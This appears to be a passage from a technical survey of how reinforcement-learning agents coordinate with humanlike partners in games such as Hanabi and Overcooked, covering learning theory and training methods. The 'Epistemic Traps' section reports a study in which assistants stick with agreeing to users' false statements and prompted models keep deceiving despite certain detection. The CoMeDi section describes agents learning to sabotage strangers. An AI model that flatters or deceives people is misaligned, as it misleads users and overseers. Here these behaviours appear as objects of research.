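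In level-k reasoning, another popular model, a level-0 player follows some simple rule, and a player at each higher level gives a best response to the level below. Suppose each member of a large group must guess a number between 0 and 100, aiming for two thirds of the group's average guess. If level-0 players average 50, level-1 players guess about 33 and level-2 players about 22. People tend to stop after a few steps, while the equilibrium guess is 0.

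An agent trained with a human clone is roughly a level-1 player, with the clone as level 0. Self-play resembles climbing many levels, which would lead towards 0 in the guessing game, but this comparison can fail for driving. If level-0 drivers keep right 60% of the time, drivers at every higher level keep right, so a self-play agent whose training run settled on the left doesn't fit any level.

Predictions based on human behavior can also fail for language models. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that models made consistent, near-optimal choices on psychological decision tasks but didn't learn from the outcomes as people do. Claude was more risk-seeking, while GPT and Gemini were more risk-averse. The models tested date from mid-2025 or earlier, but it will probably remain a mistake to assume that a partner learns as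 people do because it performs as well as they do.

### Does experience correct the mistake?

Many of the agents described so far can't correct a misreading, because their developers fix their policies before the test. An ideal learner could do better. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) studies players who repeat a game forever and see everyone's past actions. Each player starts with beliefs about the others' strategies, updates them by Bayes' rule, and always plays a best response to its current beliefs. If those beliefs are compatible with the strategies the others actually use, the players come to predict each other accurately and their play approaches an equilibrium of the repeated game.

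The simplest way to meet this condition is for each player to give the others' true strategies some positive weight at the start, however small. Economists call this a grain of truth. To see why it is enough, let w be the initial weight on the truth, P(h) the true probability of a history of play h, and B(h) the probability that the learner gave it in advance. The learner's beliefs include the truth with weight w, so B(h) ≥ wP(h), and therefore:

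ln(P(h) / B(h)) ≤ ln(1/w)

The left side adds up how much worse the learner has predicted than someone who knew the truth. With w = 1%, the total can't exceed 4.6 over any number of rounds, so the learner can't keep making large errors.

In the hint example, suppose the listener starts 90% sure that its partner follows the self-play convention, with a 10% chance that the hint is uninformative, and that the hint is equally frequent in both cases. Its confidence in the convention falls to 74% after one failed play, 48% after two, and 23% after three, but by then the game is over. If it had given the second possibility no weight at all, it would attribute every failure to bad luck, however many there were. Accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a good result either, since two players who predict each other perfectly can still be using the worse of two conventions.

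In *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, Nachbar (1996) found a serious obstacle to designing an agent whose beliefs are broad enough to include any reasonable partner. No learner can predict everyone, because for any method of prediction there is an opponent who does the opposite of what it predicts. If the method gives "left" a probability above ½, this opponent goes right, and otherwise it goes left. The prediction is then off by at least ½ every time.

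Each player's beliefs about the other have to be limited to some set of strategies. Nachbar asked whether the sets could be chosen in a way that treats both players alike and includes trivial variants of every strategy in a set, such as the same strategy with the actions swapped. He proved that in many repeated games, it is then impossible for both players to be able to learn every strategy in the other's set and also have a best response within their own.

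Matching pennies shows why. Player 1 wins a round if two coins match, and player 2 wins if they differ. For any deterministic strategy s that player 1 uses, player 2 has a strategy s′ that beats it in every round. If player 1 could learn to predict s′, it would stop playing s. Playing s throughout can therefore be optimal only if player 1 was sure from the start that it would never face s′. But s′ is s with the actions swapped, so a fair set of strategies that includes s for one player also includes s′ for the other.

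The same happens if each player expects the other to follow a fairly simple program. The best response has to exploit any simple program it might meet, which makes it too complicated to be one of the programs the other player expects. As Nachbar (1997) later put it, under beliefs of this kind each player chooses a strategy that its opponent was certain would not be played. Learning may still succeed, but being open-minded isn't enough to guarantee it.

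Norman (2022) argues in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* that players need to be able to learn only the play that results when everyone is optimising. They don't need to be able to learn the play of a partner who ruins your score by sacrificing their own. Suppose each player believes the other chooses every move at random with fixed probabilities. This is false at first, because both are adapting. In a coordination game such as choosing which side to pass on, both may settle on keeping right every time. That is a fixed probability of 100%, so their beliefs have become true. In matching pennies, the players never settle like this.

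Some very broad sets of strategies avoid Nachbar's result. The set in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) does so by including random strategies without a deterministic counterpart. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) also shows how to build players that meet Kalai and Lehrer's conditions. These players need an idealised oracle that a real program can only approximate, so the construction proves that a grain of truth is possible but doesn't provide a practical way to train agents.

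Norman's argument is less reassuring in a mixed population, because a behavioural clone isn't optimising, so its partner can't rule out a move just because it would be foolish. Nachbar's difficulty, however, arises when both sides choose best responses to their beliefs. A learner paired with a fixed clone has an easier task, because it only needs to include something like the clone among the partners it considers. Agents that infer their partner's type also start this way.

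### The best wrong model

If an agent's beliefs leave out the truth entirely, it can still learn, but towards the wrong answer. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, describe where this process can end. Suppose that an agent can consider only models labelled by θ in some set Θ. Model θ gives a probability Q_θ(y | x) to each outcome y of action x, while the true probability is Q(y | x). If the agent takes action x with probability σ(x), its best-fitting model minimises:

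K(σ, θ) = Σ_x σ(x) Σ_y Q(y | x) ln(Q(y | x) / Q_θ(y | x))

In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, each agent believes only its best-fitting models and follows the policy that would be best if those beliefs were right. An ordinary equilibrium also requires the beliefs to be correct.

In one of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, an instructor praises good performances and criticises bad ones. The students' results vary at random, and feedback has no effect on them. A student who has done unusually badly will probably do better next time anyway, so criticism appears to work and praise appears to backfire. An instructor who doesn't consider this explanation becomes too critical, and more teaching doesn't correct the belief that criticism works.

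The same thing can happen with hints. Suppose the listener can only consider models in which hinted cards are playable 60% to 90% of the time. The true rate is 30%, so 60% fits best. If a successful play gains 1 point and a failed one loses 1, the listener expects to gain 0.2 points per hinted card but actually loses 0.4 on average. It keeps playing them because no other model it can consider fits the losses better.

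An agent can also keep a wrong belief by never testing it. The formula weights each action by how often the agent takes it, so actions it avoids don't count. For example, an agent that refuses to rely on its partner never finds out whether the partner is reliable.

Esponda and Pouzo proved that if the players' behaviour converges, it converges to a Berk–Nash equilibrium, but it may never converge. The learners in their model also treat the environment as stationary and ignore how their own actions might change what others do later. These assumptions fit a frozen clone much better than a partner that is also learning.

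In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) apply this theory to AI. They prove results about a single agent in a stationary environment, using a refinement of the theory that also covers behaviour that never settles. In one model, an assistant can either agree with a user's mistake or correct it. Users approve with probability p_S if it agrees and p_H if it corrects them. The assistant wrongly assumes that these probabilities add up to 1, so it models them as θ and 1 − θ.

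Suppose p_S is 70% and p_H is 90%. An assistant that always agrees sees 70% approval, concludes that correcting people would get only 30%, and goes on agreeing. An assistant that always corrects sees 90% and goes on correcting. Both habits are stable, although correcting gets more approval. If the rates are 30% and 40%, neither habit is stable, because the assistant always expects the other to get more approval and keeps switching. Xu and colleagues proved that only honesty can persist when p_H is above 50% and p_S is below it. An agent without the false assumption would need only p_H > p_S.

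In a second model, an agent earns 10 by being honest, earns 100 if it deceives successfully and loses 100 if it gets caught. Deception does better on average only if the chance of getting caught is below 45%. An agent that can't believe this chance is above 10% will always deceive, however often it gets caught.

Xu and colleagues also ran experiments on six language models, without retraining them. In the first, a model chose whether to agree with a user's false statement or correct it, then received a score of 0 or 1. The prompt included the model's last ten rounds. The results broadly matched the theory. Models were reliably honest where the theory predicts that only honesty lasts, results varied widely when both answers usually earned approval, and models switched most often when both usually failed. Xu and colleagues go too far in saying that this "definitively rules out" standard equilibrium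 models, because a learner without the false assumption could also stick with the first answer that worked, or keep switching when it could see only ten discouraging rounds.

In the second experiment, system prompts made the models overconfident, pessimistic or conflicted about getting caught. Overconfident models kept deceiving nearly all the time even as detection became certain, and pessimistic ones almost never deceived even when there was no risk. This shows that a prompt can outweigh a short record of contrary evidence, but not that ordinary training leaves models unable to hold certain beliefs, which the theorem assumes. Neither experiment included a second agent that was learning.

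### Being wrong about what the other expects

Besides misjudging what a partner will do, an agent can misjudge what its partner expects it to do, which is a second-order error. Suppose one of the Tartu self-play cars, which often give way on the main road, meets a humanlike car waiting on a side road. Each car expects the other to go first, so both wait.

The Tartu car and the humanlike car each then conclude from what they see that the other will wait. If they act on this at the same moment, they both pull out. Each was right about what the other had just done but missed that the other had changed its expectations too. If each sets off independently with probability p at a given moment, the chance that exactly one goes is 2p(1 − p), which is at most ½. If both correct their mistake immediately (p = 1), they are certain to meet in the junction.

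A second-order error about hints can lead an agent to the wrong remedy. Suppose a humanlike player gives a hint to warn its partner not to discard a card, and the partner plays the card and fails. If the humanlike player assumes the partner understood the warning, the partner will seem reckless, and giving fewer hints might seem sensible. If it realises that the partner expected a different kind of hint, it can choose one that the partner will read correctly. The same confusion can make agents misjudge each other's offers when they bargain.

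The closest experimental evidence comes from Carroll and colleagues' games with people. In the Cramped Room layout, people learned which route the self-play agents kept to and stayed out of the way. The agent trained with a behavioural clone couldn't take advantage of this adaptation, because the clone had never adapted to its partner. Carroll and colleagues present these observations as speculation. The players who adapted were also people rather than humanlike agents, and a behavioural clone with a fixed policy might never learn to step aside.

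## Can an agent fit in with humanlike partners without human data?

Human data is slow and expensive to collect, and many tasks have none. Several research groups have therefore tried to train agents to work with people, or with imitations of people, without using human data. Some of their methods discourage an agent from learning arbitrary conventions, so that an unfamiliar partner has fewer to guess. Others train the agent with many different partners or tasks, so that an unfamiliar partner's habits are less likely to confuse it.

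### Other-play

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* explains its method with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers. They get 1 point if they pull the same lever and nothing if they don't. Since nothing distinguishes the levers, they match 10% of the time. Now suppose one lever gives only 0.9 points. If both players choose randomly among the other nine, they match one time in nine and average 0.11 points. They would do much better if both pulled the one lever that is different, which would get them 0.9 points every time. Self-play doesn't find this solution, because two copies that train together can agree on one of the 1-point levers.

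Other-play finds it by using the game's symmetries. A symmetry φ is a way of relabelling the states, actions and observations that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged, such as swapping two of the 1-point levers. Let Φ be the set of all such relabellings, φ(π) the policy π after relabelling, and J(π¹, π²) the expected score of two players. Self-play maximises J(π¹, π²). Other-play maximises its average over all the relabellings:

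π\* = argmax_π E_{φ∼Φ} [J(π¹, φ(π²))]

An agent that favours one 1-point lever now has a partner that is equally likely to favour any of the nine, so it averages 0.11. An agent that pulls the 0.9 lever still gets 0.9, because no other lever has the same payoff and so no symmetry can swap it with another.

In Hanabi the five colours are interchangeable, so there are 5! = 120 ways to relabel them. During training, each player sees its own random relabelling of the colours. If one player uses the hint "red" to mean "play your newest card", its partner may see the hint as blue or green, so the code stops working and neither player learns it.

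In tests of 12 agents trained with each version of the method, ordinary self-play agents averaged about 24 points when paired with themselves but only 2.52 with agents from other training runs. Other-play alone raised the average with agents from other runs to 15.32. Training the agents to predict which cards they could play or discard, without other-play, raised it to 17.65, and combining the two changes raised it to 22.07.

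The team also recruited 20 members of a board game club, who each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. However, the team let players keep their points when a third mistake ended the game, which happened in 45% of games with the other-play agent and 85% of those with the self-play agent. Those games score zero under the usual rule, so the averages could have been at most 0.55 × 25 = 13.75 points with the other-play agent and 0.15 × 25 = 3.75 with the self-play agent.

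Other-play doesn't eliminate all private codes. In Hanabi, one agent used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are relabelled. Unlike colours, ranks aren't interchangeable, because players have to play the cards in order from 1 to 5, so hints about rank can still acquire arbitrary meanings.

The developers also have to know the symmetries in advance. *Expected Return Symmetries* removes this requirement by learning relabellings from play. The method accepts any relabelling that preserves the expected scores of policies, a larger set than the game's exact symmetries. The resulting agents coordinated significantly better.

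Other-play can't choose a side of the road. Suppose one driver keeps right with probability p and the other with probability q. They match with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), or p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q if one driver's labels are swapped. These add up to 1, so averaged over the two labelings, the drivers match half the time whatever their policies. People do agree on a side, but for historical reasons that aren't in the rules of the game. In *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) raise the broader objection that even when a game has an option that stands out, like the 0.9 lever, people don't always choose it, because their conventions also come from personal context and earlier interactions.

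### Off-belief learning

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that stops agents from reading private meanings into each other's moves. The method starts with a fixed base policy π₀ and trains a new policy π₁. The agent interprets earlier actions as if they all came from π₀, and plans as if everyone will follow π₁ from now on.

The simplest choice for π₀ is a player that acts at random. Such a player hints at playable and useless cards equally often, so its choice of hint reveals nothing. The hint's literal content is still informative, because the rules guarantee that a card hinted as green is green, whoever gives the hint. Hu and colleagues call a policy grounded if it relies only on information of this kind.

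Before training a Hanabi agent, the researchers train a separate network, the belief model, on games played by π₀. It learns to predict the cards in a player's hand from what that player has observed. One update of the agent then works like this:

1. On its turn, the agent chooses an action, such as a hint or playing a card.
2. The belief model proposes a hand that the agent might be holding, and the program puts it in an imaginary copy of the game in place of the real hand.
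3. The program carries out the agent's action in this copy, and the partner replies there according to the current version of π₁.
4. The program adds the rewards from these two moves to the estimated value of the agent's best next action.
5. Training moves the agent's estimate for its original action towards this total.

Write Q(a | τ) for the agent's estimate of the future score if it takes action a after observing the history τ. With a prime (′) for anything that happens in the imaginary copy, the target in step 4 is:

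r′ₜ + r′ₜ₊₁ + max_a Q(a | τ′ₜ₊₂)

The real game continues with the real cards, and its only purpose is to supply situations for further updates.

Suppose the partner gives a certain hint only when a card is playable. In ordinary self-play, the agent would learn that playing the hinted card usually works. In off-belief learning, the imaginary card is playable only as often as it would be after the same hint from a random player. Playing it often fails in the imaginary copy of the game, so the agent doesn't learn to treat the hint as a signal to play the card.

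Hu and colleagues proved that a given π₀ leads to only one π₁, provided that the agent keeps a little randomness in its choices. The agent takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q(a | τ)/T), where T is a positive number that sets the amount of randomness. The proof works backward from the last turn, when the agent is uncertain only about the hidden cards. π₀ determines what the agent should believe about those cards, which fixes the value of every action and therefore the action probabilities. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier turn. The argument fails in self-play because a hint's meaning depends on the policy that the agents are still learning. They could learn to use "red" to mean "play", but "discard" would work equally well.

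In one small game, Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog. She can signal to Bob with a light bulb without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that he can see the pet, or end the game and score 1 point. If Bob guesses the pet correctly they get 10 points, and if he guesses wrongly they lose 10. Self-play agents used the bulb, but agents from different runs didn't always agree on what it meant, so when paired they scored +10 about half the time and −10 otherwise. Agents trained with off-belief learning removed the barrier and earned 5 with every partner. An agent trained as a best response to a random partner ended the game, because showing Bob the pet doesn't help if he guesses at random. Off-belief learning avoids this because Alice expects Bob to act sensibly from now on, though she infers nothing from his past actions.

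A grounded agent wastes information, since partners usually have reasons for their moves. Hu and colleagues therefore repeat the process, using the grounded policy (level 1) as the base policy for level 2, level 2 as the base for level 3, and so on. A level 2 agent interprets earlier moves as those of a competent level 1 player. If its partner passes up a move that looks good, the agent infers that the partner probably knows something that makes the move worse.

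The table shows average scores in two-player Hanabi. The last column is for games with a plain behavioural clone of human players.

| Agent | With itself | With agents from other runs | With a human clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Other-play** | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| **Off-belief, level 1** | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| **Off-belief, level 2** | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| **Off-belief, level 3** | 23.93 | 23.68 | 16.54 |
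| **Off-belief, level 4** | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Nearly 21 points is a high score for agents with no conventions. Level 2 adds about 2.5 points with the human clone, and the next two levels together add less than one. Higher levels rely more on interpretation. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) reports that a measure of how far agents go beyond the literal content of hints rises from 1.57 percentage points at level 1 to 21.68 at level 5. The small figure at level 1 is consistent with the theory because, as *The Convention Gap* (2026) points out, a level 1 agent interprets its partner as a random player, but its partner in self-play is another trained agent.

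More interpretation doesn't help with every partner. Hu and colleagues also paired their agents with two reward-trained agents, one that relied mainly on rank hints and one that relied mainly on colour hints. From level 2 to level 4, the score with the colour-hinting agent rose from 18.74 to 21.78, while the score with the rank-hinting agent fell from 15.99 to 14.46.

The uniqueness result requires players to take turns. When players act simultaneously, the developers can put their choices in an artificial order and hide the first choice until the second is made, but this doesn't solve the lever game. The second player assumes that the first chose at random, so it expects 0.1 points from a 1-point lever and only 0.09 from the 0.9-point lever. It picks one of the nine 1-point levers, with no reason to prefer any of them. The first player's best choice is then also one of those nine, so they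 match one time in nine. *Expected Return Symmetries* also gives the lever game as a case where off-belief learning fails completely.

### Practising with a population

Fictitious co-play, the method of *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, lets agents form arbitrary conventions and then trains another agent to cope with them. The researchers train 32 agents separately by self-play in a version of Overcooked. They save a copy of each one before training, when it reaches half its final score, and at the end. The 96 saved copies become partners whose policies stay fixed while a new agent learns a best response to all of them.

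The fully trained partners have different habits, and their earlier versions have different levels of skill. The variation in skill mattered a great deal. An agent that has practised only with experts has no experience with a partner that stands idle or brings the wrong item. With a human proxy, the new agent and its partner delivered an average of 10.6 soups per game across five kitchens, but only 4.7 if the agent had trained without the earlier versions. With a partner that acted at random, the average was 8.6 with the earlier versions in training and 1.0 without them.

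Fictitious co-play also scored higher with the human proxy than an agent trained with a human clone. In a study with 114 people, it again scored higher than the clone-trained agent, and people preferred it as a partner. But the team recorded only five human games per kitchen and trained the clone on half of that data. The result shows that training with many artificial partners can be more useful than training with one imitation made from little data.

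More randomness in the training population doesn't necessarily make it more useful. *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2021) rewards each member of a population for taking actions that the population as a whole rarely takes. The final agent then practises most often with the partners it finds hardest. The reward produces visibly more varied cooks, but they can differ in ways that don't matter to a partner. If one cook takes a different route to the pot and never gets in anyone's way, its partner doesn't need to learn anything new.

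### Looking for incompatible conventions

CoMeDi, which Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh introduced in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, treats two conventions as different if they work badly together. It trains a series of conventions by self-play, and each new one has to score well with itself and badly with the earlier convention it works best with.

In the Blind Bandits game described above, many policies reach the S payoff, and all of them are compatible with each other. Once CoMeDi has found one of these, another would earn S with itself but lose the same amount for being compatible with the first. The second convention can therefore do well only by earning G, and in the experiments it consistently earned G.

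Penalising compatibility can also teach agents to sabotage strangers. A cook might start each game by putting a plate in an odd place, the kind of signal that Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh call a handshake. If its partner picks the plate up, the cook recognises a copy of itself and works normally. Otherwise it stops working, which keeps the score low and makes an ordinary convention look like a new one. An agent that practises with saboteurs learns little about people, who don't usually behave like this.

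CoMeDi prevents sabotage with mixed-play. For a random part of the game, the program chooses the players' moves from a mixture of self-play and play with the earlier convention. It then switches to ordinary self-play without notice, and the agents learn only from the rewards after the switch. A cook that sees an untouched plate can no longer conclude that its partner is a stranger. It might be about to play with its own copy, so sabotage would lower a score that it has to maximise. The full quantity that training minimises for the nth convention is:

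L(πₙ) = −J(πₙ, πₙ) + αJ(πₙ, π\*) − βJ_M(πₙ, π\*)

Here π\* is the most compatible earlier convention, J_M is the score in mixed-play, and α and β set the weight of each part.

One test of β used a game in which two players move along a line of five positions and try to land on the same one. Stepping off the line ends the game with a large penalty. Without mixed-play, a player deliberately did this in 16% of games with the earlier convention. With β = 0.5, this never happened, and the new convention got a perfect score with itself. With β = 1, the pressure to be different was too weak, and 24% of games with the earlier convention had perfect scores.

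For Overcooked, the team trained one final agent to imitate eight conventions while also learning from self-play. In the Coordination Ring layout, 25 people averaged 3.68 with this agent, 2.48 with a version trained without mixed-play, and 2.08 with a plain self-play agent. The average with an expert human partner was 3.25.

The team then looked at which of the eight conventions each person's games resembled most. For 20 of the 25 people, it was the first, which came from plain self-play, yet the plain self-play agent scored lowest. It had apparently learned the overall strategy most people used, but no one followed a single convention throughout. CoMeDi seems to have helped partly by covering other strategies and partly by preparing the agent for departures from its usual one.

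### Varying the task

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, trained an agent alongside a copy of itself in many different kitchens. Let S(π, σ, m) be the score of policies π and σ in task m (here, a kitchen). Fictitious co-play fixes m and maximises the average of S(π, σ, m) over many partners σ. Cross-environment cooperation instead maximises the average of S(π, π, m) over many tasks m.

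Training on varied tasks makes it harder for agents to rely on a fixed routine. In one game, two agents must reach different green squares. If the squares never move, the agents can learn that one always goes up and the other down. But each agent has to watch where the other is going if the squares and starting positions change every time. An agent trained with these changes scored 0.931 on a layout it had never seen, with partners from other training runs, compared with 0.955 for an ideal partner.

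For Overcooked, Jha and colleagues wrote a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ kitchens and trained agents across these kitchens for three billion steps. They then tested the agents in two kitchens, Counter Circuit and Coordination Ring, with 40 people in each. These cross-environment agents had never seen either kitchen, but they scored higher with people than fictitious co-play agents that had trained there. They scored lower than E3T, a form of self-play in which the partner sometimes moves at random and the agent learns to predict its actions. Even so, people rated the cross-environment agents as easier to work with, and these agents had the fewest collisions. Jha and colleagues think the agents learned a general habit of getting out of the way. Such a habit lowers the score when the person is following a poor plan.

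Kang and colleagues get varied partners without generating new tasks. Their method, state-blocked coordination, penalises partners for coming near particular states, which makes them find other ways to do the task. If a partner loses points for using the corridor above the counter, for example, it learns to go below. The main agent has no such penalty and isn't told which states are blocked, so it has to work with whatever detours its partners take. During training, the method gradually stops blocking states that are essential to the task, such as picking up a plate, because the agent learns very little from partners that can't complete the task.

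In the four-destination game, self-play agents averaged 77 with agents from other runs, compared with 236 for fictitious co-play and 957 for state blocking. The table shows the average scores of separately trained agents playing Overcooked together.

| Kitchen | Self-play | Fictitious co-play | Cross-environment cooperation | State blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Counter Circuit** | 32 | 107 | 52 | 168 |
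| **Coordination Ring** | 41 | 166 | 175 | 316 |
| **Cramped Room** | 187 | 227 | 219 | 256 |
| **Forced Coordination** | 10 | 140 | 81 | 160 |

State blocking also scored highest in all five standard kitchens when 40 people played with the agents, and it had the fewest collisions per delivery. Kang and colleagues tuned their method for each environment but used published settings for the other methods, so some of its lead may come from tuning.

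### Partners that can change too

The agents in these populations usually have fixed habits, so an agent that trains with them learns to follow its partner, even when the partner could easily switch to something better. ConventionPlay, a method by Sriraman and colleagues, prepares an agent for partners that differ in flexibility.

The method first trains a group of agents by self-play and sorts them by convention, based on how well they score together. It then trains a second group whose members can each adapt to some, but not all, of these conventions. The final agent practises with both groups. Since it can't tell at the start whether a partner is flexible, it learns to try a valuable convention for a few moves and drop it if the partner doesn't follow.

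In a repeated game where two players must choose matching actions with different payoffs, ConventionPlay got 52.6% of the maximum with partly flexible partners, compared with 24.0% for fictitious co-play. With inflexible partners it got 36.6%, less than the 37.4% for fictitious co-play, because it used three to six moves trying to influence partners that couldn't adapt. Across the three test games, when some conventions had higher payoffs than others, it typically gained 10–50% with flexible partners and lost up to 5% with inflexible ones.

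This trade-off matters in a mixed population, where attempts to lead are wasted if most partners are clones that can't change their habits. The experiments treated every convention as equally common. They also included no people, who might find a partner's tests annoying or confusing.

### The Hanabi challenge

The inventors of many of these methods designed their own tests. The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge, set up by Dizdarević and colleagues in 2025, tests several of the methods with the same humanlike partners in Hanabi. To build these partners, the team cloned the play in 101,096 two-player games, then improved the clones through self-play while keeping them close to the originals.

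To check that the two resulting proxies were still humanlike, the researchers had them predict moves in human games they hadn't trained on. Both got 63% right, 3 and 8 percentage points less than the clones they came from. When they played a card, the proxies also knew roughly as much about it as people did. On a scale from 0 (neither colour nor rank known) to 1 (both known), they averaged 0.43 and 0.44, and the human players averaged 0.44. The extra training made the proxies much more reliable. The clones scored zero in 11% and 18% of games with copies of themselves, while the proxies did so in 0.1% or less.

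The team keeps the proxies on its own server, so developers can't train with them. Developers have to register an agent in advance and get one run of 1,000 games. They may use 1,858 of the human two-player games for training. The table shows the results from the original paper.

| Agent | Human games used | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Off-belief learning, level 4** | None | 21.04 | 22 |
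| **Best response to a clone** | 1,858 | 19.41 | 20 |
| **Fictitious co-play** | None | 14.01 | 16 |
| **Other-play** | None | 13.91 | 19 |
| **Clone improved by anchored self-play** | 1,858 | 12.76 | 15 |
| **Plain self-play** | None | 10.16 | 14 |
| **Plain clone** | 1,858 | 2.12 | 0 |
| **The proxies themselves** | 101,096 | 22.76 | 23 |

Off-belief learning comes within two points of the proxies without having seen a human game. The researchers also trained a best response to a clone made from the full set of more than 100,000 human games. It averaged 22.59, about a point and a half more than off-belief learning. With only 1,858 games, none of the methods they tried improved on off-belief learning. Off-belief learning also predicted human moves fairly well, with an error of 1.33, not far above the plain clone's 0.86.

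Most of the means are lower than the medians because a third mistake reduces the score to zero. Other-play scored 19 or more in at least half of its games, but its mean was only 13.91. If the games it finished averaged 20 points, about 30% of all its games ended in zero. A similar estimate for off-belief learning gives a failure rate of only about 4%. The plain clone and the language model DeepSeek-R1 both had medians of zero, so each failed in at least half of its games, DeepSeek-R1 even when the prompt described the human players' conventions. Someone choosing a partner for a single important task might care more about these failures than about the average score.

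### How far the Hanabi result goes

All the human games came from hanab.live, whose players follow a written collection of strategies called the H-group conventions. Dizdarević and colleagues point out that players mix and adapt these strategies, so the records contain a variety of styles. But a casual player who has never heard of the conventions could play very differently. Hu and colleagues trained their clone on games from a different site, Board Game Arena, and off-belief learning averaged only 16.76 with it. That clone had no further training to make it reliable, so the lower score doesn't show how much the change of community matters. Off-belief learning beat other-play by a wide margin with both kinds of partner.

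The proxies also aren't people, who might get tired, learn the agent's habits, or stop trusting its hints after a bad game. Dizdarević and colleagues describe tests with human players as future work, and Hu and colleagues didn't run any. So there is less evidence from real people for the best-scoring method in the challenge than for some of the methods it beat.

The result also covers only two players. The team had no trained off-belief agent for three-player Hanabi. In that game, the proxies averaged 20.86 when they played together, and no agent restricted to the released human games averaged more than 15 with the proxies. In Hu and colleagues' three-player tests with a clone, the best off-belief agent scored 14.09 and other-play scored 12.18, a much smaller lead than with two players.

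Fictitious co-play beat a clone-trained agent in Overcooked, but in Hanabi it scored more than five points less than a clone-trained agent did. Dizdarević and colleagues conclude that training with a population may not be enough in complex games with hidden information. They base this on a single training run with 36 self-play agents, each saved at four stages. A larger population might have done better.

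Overcooked and Hanabi can still be expected to differ, because an Overcooked agent can see where its partner is going and move aside, even if the partner's habits are new to it. In Hanabi, an agent has to know what a hint means before it can respond well. The 36 self-play agents probably had private codes that were as unfamiliar to people as to the other agents, and an agent that learns many such codes still doesn't learn the one people use.

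Off-belief learning, by contrast, suits Hanabi better than Overcooked. Hanabi's rules require every hint to be literally true, and human conventions build on that literal meaning, so an agent that starts from it already has something in common with people. In Overcooked, both cooks can see the whole kitchen and move at the same time, so the agent has no hidden information to reconsider, and the proof that the method has a single solution doesn't apply. *Expected Return Symmetries* reports that the method is difficult to apply even in OvercookedV2, which does hide information from the cooks.

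## How much human data does a reward-trained agent need?

An agent can learn from reward alone that crashing is bad, but it needs human examples to settle questions the reward leaves open, such as which side of the road to use. Several research groups have therefore tried to use reinforcement learning to teach an agent skill and human data only to teach it conventions. Their main method rewards the agent as usual but subtracts a penalty for departing from an anchor policy, which is a fixed policy trained to imitate human play.

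### A reward with a penalty

Jacob and colleagues call their version of this method piKL. The agent maximises:

U(π) = u(π) − λ·KL(π‖τ)

Here u(π) is the expected reward of the agent's policy π, τ is the anchor policy, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL(π‖τ) = Σ_a π(a) ln(π(a) / τ(a))

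The divergence is zero if the two policies are the same. It grows as the agent puts more probability on actions that the anchor rarely takes. If the agent always takes an action that the anchor takes 10% of the time, the divergence is ln 10, or about 2.3.

When the value Q(a) of each action is fixed, a short formula gives the best policy. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes the derivation. At the best policy, the agent can't gain by moving a little probability from one action to another, so this quantity must be the same for every action:

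Q(a) − λ(ln(π(a) / τ(a)) + 1)

Solving for π(a) gives:

π(a) ∝ τ(a) exp(Q(a) / λ)

The symbol ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled so that they add up to 1. Suppose people nearly always choose action A, so the anchor gives A 90% and B 10%, but A is worth 0 and B is worth 1. With λ = 1, the agent chooses B with probability:

π(B) = 0.1e¹ / (0.9e⁰ + 0.1e¹) = 0.272 / 1.172 ≈ 23%

The probability rises to 45% with λ = 0.5 and to over 99.9% with λ = 0.1.

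If A and B are worth the same, the exponentials cancel, and the agent chooses between them in the same proportions as the anchor, however small λ is. The method suits coordination problems because a tiny penalty can settle an arbitrary choice, such as left or right, but hardly restrains the agent when one action is clearly better. If the anchor gives every action the same probability, the formula becomes the noisy-choice model described above, with β = 1/λ.

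In a game, the value of an action also depends on what the other players do. Jacob and colleagues' Diplomacy agent therefore simulates each turn many times before it moves. In every round of the simulation, each player draws a set of orders using a version of the formula, then updates its estimate of how well each of its options does against the orders the others drew. The players' average policies approach an equilibrium of a modified game that penalizes every player for departing from human play.

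With λ = 0.1, the agent predicted people's orders as accurately as the plain clone and, against six clones, scored 1.4 times as much as another clone would. With λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% more than a similar search without a penalty and predicted people about 6% better. A mild penalty therefore made the agent stronger, probably because it made the search's predictions of humanlike opponents more accurate.

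### Allowing for different kinds of player

Using a single λ means assuming that every player is equally close to the anchor. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) replaces it with a range of values, in a method called DiL-piKL. Each value of λ represents a type of player. Players with a high λ mostly do what the clone would do, while players with a low λ choose whatever scores best.

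In the example with actions A and B, suppose half the players have λ = 1 and half have λ = 0.1. On average they choose A about 38% of the time. An agent that assumed everyone had λ = 0.1 would expect A less than once in 2,000 turns, so it would be unprepared for a common human mistake.

The λ that the agent assumes for the other players can differ from the one it uses itself. Several familiar methods are special cases.

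| λ assumed for others | λ the agent uses | Resulting policy |
|---|---|---|
| **Very high** | Very high | Plain clone |
| **Very high** | 0 | Best response to the clone |
| **0** | 0 | Ordinary equilibrium |
| **A range** | Low | DiL-piKL |

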